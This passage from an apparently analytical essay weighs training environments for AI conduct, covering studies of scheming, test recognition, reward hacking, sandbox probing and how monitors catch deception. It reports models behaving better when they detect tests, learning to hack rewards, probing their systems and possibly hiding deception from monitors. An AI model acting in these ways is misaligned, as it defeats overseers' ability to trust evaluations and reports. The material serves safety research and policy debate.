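It is harder to rule out that the model had learned to recognise tests. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained models against scheming, in which a model hides its pursuit of goals its developers don't want. The training reduced covert rule-breaking, but the models often recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did. This awareness also rose during ordinary capability training. Test results could therefore improve more than behaviour in real use.

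Jagadeesh and colleagues address the possibility that the model recognizes tests with 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, which contain fewer cues that it is being tested. The mean gain on these was 3.6 points, which implies a mean of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Part of the overall gain could therefore depend on test-like prompts, though the real prompts may have left less room for improvement. The model still improved on most of the 16, so recognition of artificial tests is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

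The paper's error bars reflect variation between test questions, not between training runs. Repeated runs varied widely in Khursheed and colleagues' study, so repeating the 5% experiment several times would make the result more reliable. Independent replication would also help, because OpenAI trained the models and built many of the evaluations.

### Whether good conduct survives pressure and later training

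A model that behaves well by default may stop doing so when a user asks it to play a harmful role. Jagadeesh and colleagues placed different instructions before the questions in five health and mental-health evaluations. The scores were:

| Instruction | Standard mix | Mix with conduct tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Act as a bad medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Give disallowed mental-health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
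| Act as a careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The conduct-trained model lost 0.119 under the bad medical role, less than half the 0.251 that the other model lost. Both improved by about the same amount under the careful role. The training therefore made the model harder to steer towards harm without making it harder to steer in general.

The team also tried to undo the conduct training by fine-tuning the model to give bad medical advice. They did the same to a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

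| Evaluation | Before reinforcement learning | After training with conduct tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the model trained with conduct tasks. The comparison can't show that the conduct tasks were responsible, since the other model had no reinforcement learning. As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, a large amount of any reinforcement learning might make some existing habits harder to change. Fine-tuning the model trained on the standard mix in the same way would distinguish between the two explanations.

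Laboratories face a different problem when they train good conduct early and then use far more computing power to train on coding and office tasks, because the later training may weaken the good conduct. The OpenAI experiment doesn't test this, because it trained on conduct tasks and standard tasks in the same run. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, it found that documents explaining the reasons for good conduct improved behaviour in new situations more than demonstrations alone did, and that some of the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

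Khursheed and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Their character-trained models learned to hack when later environments rewarded it, and even training on ordinary coding tasks weakened an unrelated preference. The effects of early training may survive neutral later rewards but not opposing ones. Keeping some conduct tasks in the mix until the end would be safer than relying on a single early stage, though the developer would still need to check that those tasks were producing a training signal.

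Making traits last is also risky if the developer chose the wrong ones or the model learned a distorted version of them, because those mistakes could then be harder to correct. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that training could lock in an undesirable persona. Corrigibility is therefore more important than its place as one of 15 listed traits suggests, and recent models remain relatively weak on it.

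### The dispute over safety-adjacent environments

Safety researchers disagree about whether outside groups should build such environments and sell them to laboratories. The question came up in November 2025 in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay in which a leader of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, called for more people to found safety organisations.

One critic, who wrote of hiring for LessWrong's operator, Lightcone Infrastructure, and appears to be its head, Oliver Habryka, argued that young founders would by default make "vaguely safety-adjacent RL environments" for large laboratories. He guessed that this would make things worse and was fairly confident that it would not make them much better. The essay's author replied that he knew of only two companies from the safety community that sold training data, compared with about 150 organisations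 promoting safety. The critic answered that the business had only recently become profitable and that many more such companies would follow.

Another commenter thought these environments were net positive, but that people with deep knowledge of AI safety could usually do something more useful. One reason they gave was that better everyday conduct makes serious misconduct easier to detect. Current models often write insecure code or claim to have succeeded at tasks they failed, so if a model did either on purpose to gain an advantage, it would look like an ordinary mistake.

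Suppose a model completes 100,000 tasks, carelessly misreports the result of 5,000 and seriously deceives its users in five. A monitor that catches 90% of each kind raises about 4,500 alarms, and only about one in 1,000 is for serious deception. If training cuts the careless reports to 100, the same monitor raises about 95 alarms, and about one in 21 is for serious deception. People could then investigate every alarm. This argument holds even if the training doesn't reduce serious deception, but it would fail if the training taught models to hide deception from the monitor.

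The same commenter also suspected that such environments would reduce some real misalignment through transfer, at least until AI systems far exceed human abilities. The suggestion that more honest models would help alignment research was more tentative. Alignment research has few clear tests, so researchers depend heavily on the model's judgement, and flattery and false confidence may do more damage than in ordinary capability research.

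The critic replied that most such environments would only make AI "more helpful" and add to capability training data. His example was an environment for navigating Wikipedia, which a founder might promote as a way to reduce false statements. He was more interested in environments for monitoring, but still wanted to examine each one.

Jagadeesh and colleagues' later results partly support both sides. Training in one domain reduced misconduct in others, as the defender suspected. But the same 5% replacement also raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, from 23.4% to 30.5%, and on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, from 71.5% to 76.2%. OpenAI presents these figures as evidence that good conduct does not reduce capability. Unless the gains come from chance differences between runs, they are also evidence of the spillover the critic expected, which is a problem for anyone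 who wants to avoid speeding up capability.

The control experiment, which used the same prompts but rewarded general helpfulness, produced no significant gain in conduct. A similar control could also test a proposed environment. A founder who says that a Wikipedia environment improves honesty could train one model in it with an ordinary reward and another with the proposed honesty reward. If both became equally honest on unrelated tasks, the honesty reward would have added nothing.

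How much the capability spillover matters depends on what the laboratory would otherwise have trained on. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that better environments are already part of the trend in AI progress. If so, one more useful environment mostly replaces another and does little to speed up AI progress. By the same argument, the safety benefit is small if the laboratory would have built the same environment anyway.

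### Fewer warnings, or better ones

The defender of these environments thought their main drawback was that they make AI companies look more competent and less risky than they are. If a model's visible faults disappear while more serious ones remain, governments and the public may lose warnings that would have led them to act.

The commenter replied to this worry that companies would probably train away embarrassing faults without outside help. A company could also respond to an incident by promising to use better environments next time, which would weaken the warning. A failure despite good environments would be harder to explain away. Researchers could still study the faults by training separate models without the conduct environments.

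The incidents of 2026 fit parts of both views. Public failures led companies to pause training and publish findings from their records. The companies also promised better environments and rewards. If models recognise the tests, conduct scores alone can't show whether hidden faults would remain after such improvements. Training a separate model without the conduct tasks would at least show what the standard mix produces, if the developer published the comparison.

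### Raising the skills that safety work needs

Choosing environments that favour safety skills is harder than choosing ones that favour good conduct, because most safety work uses general skills. Alignment researchers write code, run experiments and interpret results, and so do researchers trying to make models more capable. Experiments on transfer give little reason to think that a mix could improve a model at one kind of research without improving it at the other. In Cheng and colleagues' study, performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains.

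A useful measure would compare how much an environment improves alignment research with how much it improves general AI research, against a baseline trained with the same amount of compute. If success rose by eight points on alignment research and seven on general AI research, the environment would mostly be training general capability, even if it were labeled a safety environment. Gains of eight points and one point would be better evidence for using it as a safety measure. Both tests would need similar room for improvement, since a point on an easy test can mean something different from a point on a hard one.

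Monitoring is a more promising candidate. A model could be rewarded for finding misconduct that researchers had planted in a transcript. The answer is checkable, and the task rewards attention to small inconsistencies, which a general coding environment may never test. Bai and colleagues found that models improved more at tracking state and recovering from errors than at reading results, so careful reading may need direct practice. But this training also teaches the model about what monitors notice. A developer could limit this by training a separate monitor instead of the model that does the work.

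Forecasting tasks, in which a model predicts the result of an experiment before seeing it, also have checkable answers. They might help people choose between safety studies, and they offer practice on problems whose answers no human grader knows in advance. But they would also help a laboratory choose between capability experiments. Restricting the questions to safety research would not prevent this if the model learned a general method of prediction.

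The evidence that a skill can be trained separately is strongest where the skill depends on unfamiliar material or a particular interface. In Cheng and colleagues' study, models improved little on logic, simulation and table problems unless they trained on them directly. Models trained on one harness also lost part of their advantage in another. Learning to use a tool for inspecting a model's internal activations, with its own commands and data formats, might therefore be a safety skill that does not spread far. The skill of deciding which experiment to run with the tool probably could not be trained separately.

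### Leaving out dangerous skills

The same evidence indicates that leaving out environments has limited value as a safety measure. A developer worried about cyberattacks could remove every environment in which the task is to exploit a vulnerability, but the model would still practise reading unfamiliar code, finding flaws and working around obstacles in ordinary software engineering. OpenAI's training records show that agents learned to probe the surrounding computer system during tasks unrelated to hacking.

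Models can also learn dangerous skills in pretraining. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training in almost any domain brings out what a model has already learned from text. If so, leaving environments out of the mix will do least to prevent dangerous skills that draw on familiar science and programming. It should do more to prevent those that require long practice with unusual tools and have little in common with the rest of the mix. Even then, someone with access to the weights could add the missing training later.

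Leaving tasks out of the mix can still slow the development of a skill. A model that has never trained on a complete attack may fail to connect steps that it can perform separately, just as practice in mathematics does not teach a model to recover from a failed command. To measure the effect, a developer could train two models with the same amount of compute, one on a mix that includes exploitation tasks and the other on a mix that replaces them with ordinary programming. If the two scored about the same on new attacks, leaving the tasks out would have little value. A large gap on attacks and a small one on software engineering would show that developers can limit attack skills without losing much software engineering skill.

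Removing environments can also remove training in restraint. An environment that lets a model test permitted systems can reward it for leaving others alone and penalise it for going outside the agreed scope. If the developer removes all such environments, the model may first meet this situation in use, with most of the skill but no specific training in respecting those limits. The health-only result suggests that restraint learned elsewhere would carry over to some degree. However, Anthropic's models took severely harmful actions in hacking exercises at rates unrelated to how often they tried to leave a sandbox, so good conduct at one kind of boundary is not enough evidence of good conduct at another.

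For cyber skills, a developer might do better to keep a few closely controlled environments whose graders reliably check that the model stays within scope, and leave out those that reward only a successful attack. The model would gain some skill, but it would also practice restraint. This tradeoff is hard to justify for a skill with few legitimate uses, so there is a stronger case for leaving out environments that train one.

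### Who could act, and what stands in the way

Laboratories have the most control because only they choose the mix, see how pass rates change and can restart a run after finding a faulty reward. The 5% experiment also suggests that price need not be an obstacle, since a language model wrote the conversations. It is harder to decide which traits to reward and to check that the grader measures them. Competition still favours conduct that customers notice, and a laboratory may hesitate to accept the extra refusals that came with the OpenAI training.

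Vendors could supply evidence with each environment, such as the exploits they tried, the share of attempts that fooled the grader, and the results under a second, stricter grader. Buyers could make payment depend on this evidence. This would improve individual environments, but vendors would still not know the final mix.

Funders could pay for environments that have public value but little commercial demand. Giving these to laboratories for free would not ensure that they are used in training, since a laboratory might run them only as tests or give them too small a share of training to matter. A funder could instead pay on condition that the laboratory trains matched models with and without the environments and reports the effects on both conduct and capability. That would be expensive at frontier scale, but trials on a smaller model could first identify environments with no useful effect.

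Regulators could require developers to disclose information about their mixes, but a list of environments would reveal little. The same list can produce very different training depending on the graders, group sizes and pass rates. More useful records would include:

- the effective share of each broad type of environment at several points in the run
- the share of environments that failed checks, and whether the developer repaired or removed them
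- the rate of detected exploits, with an estimate of how many the detector misses
- the conduct that graders reward or penalise, and the tests of whether it transfers

Developers have reason to keep some of this private, because environments are expensive to build and publishing a grader's weaknesses could help later models exploit them. Giving an independent auditor confidential access would avoid much of the problem, although the auditor would need enough transcripts to check the developer's classifications.

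Before a large training run begins, a regulator could also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system or activity is acceptably safe. The developer would have to explain how it had screened the planned environments and what would make it stop the run. But approval before the run could cover only the nominal mix. The effective mix shifts as the model improves, and a newly found exploit could raise a faulty environment's share of it, so the developer would need to update the safety case during the run.
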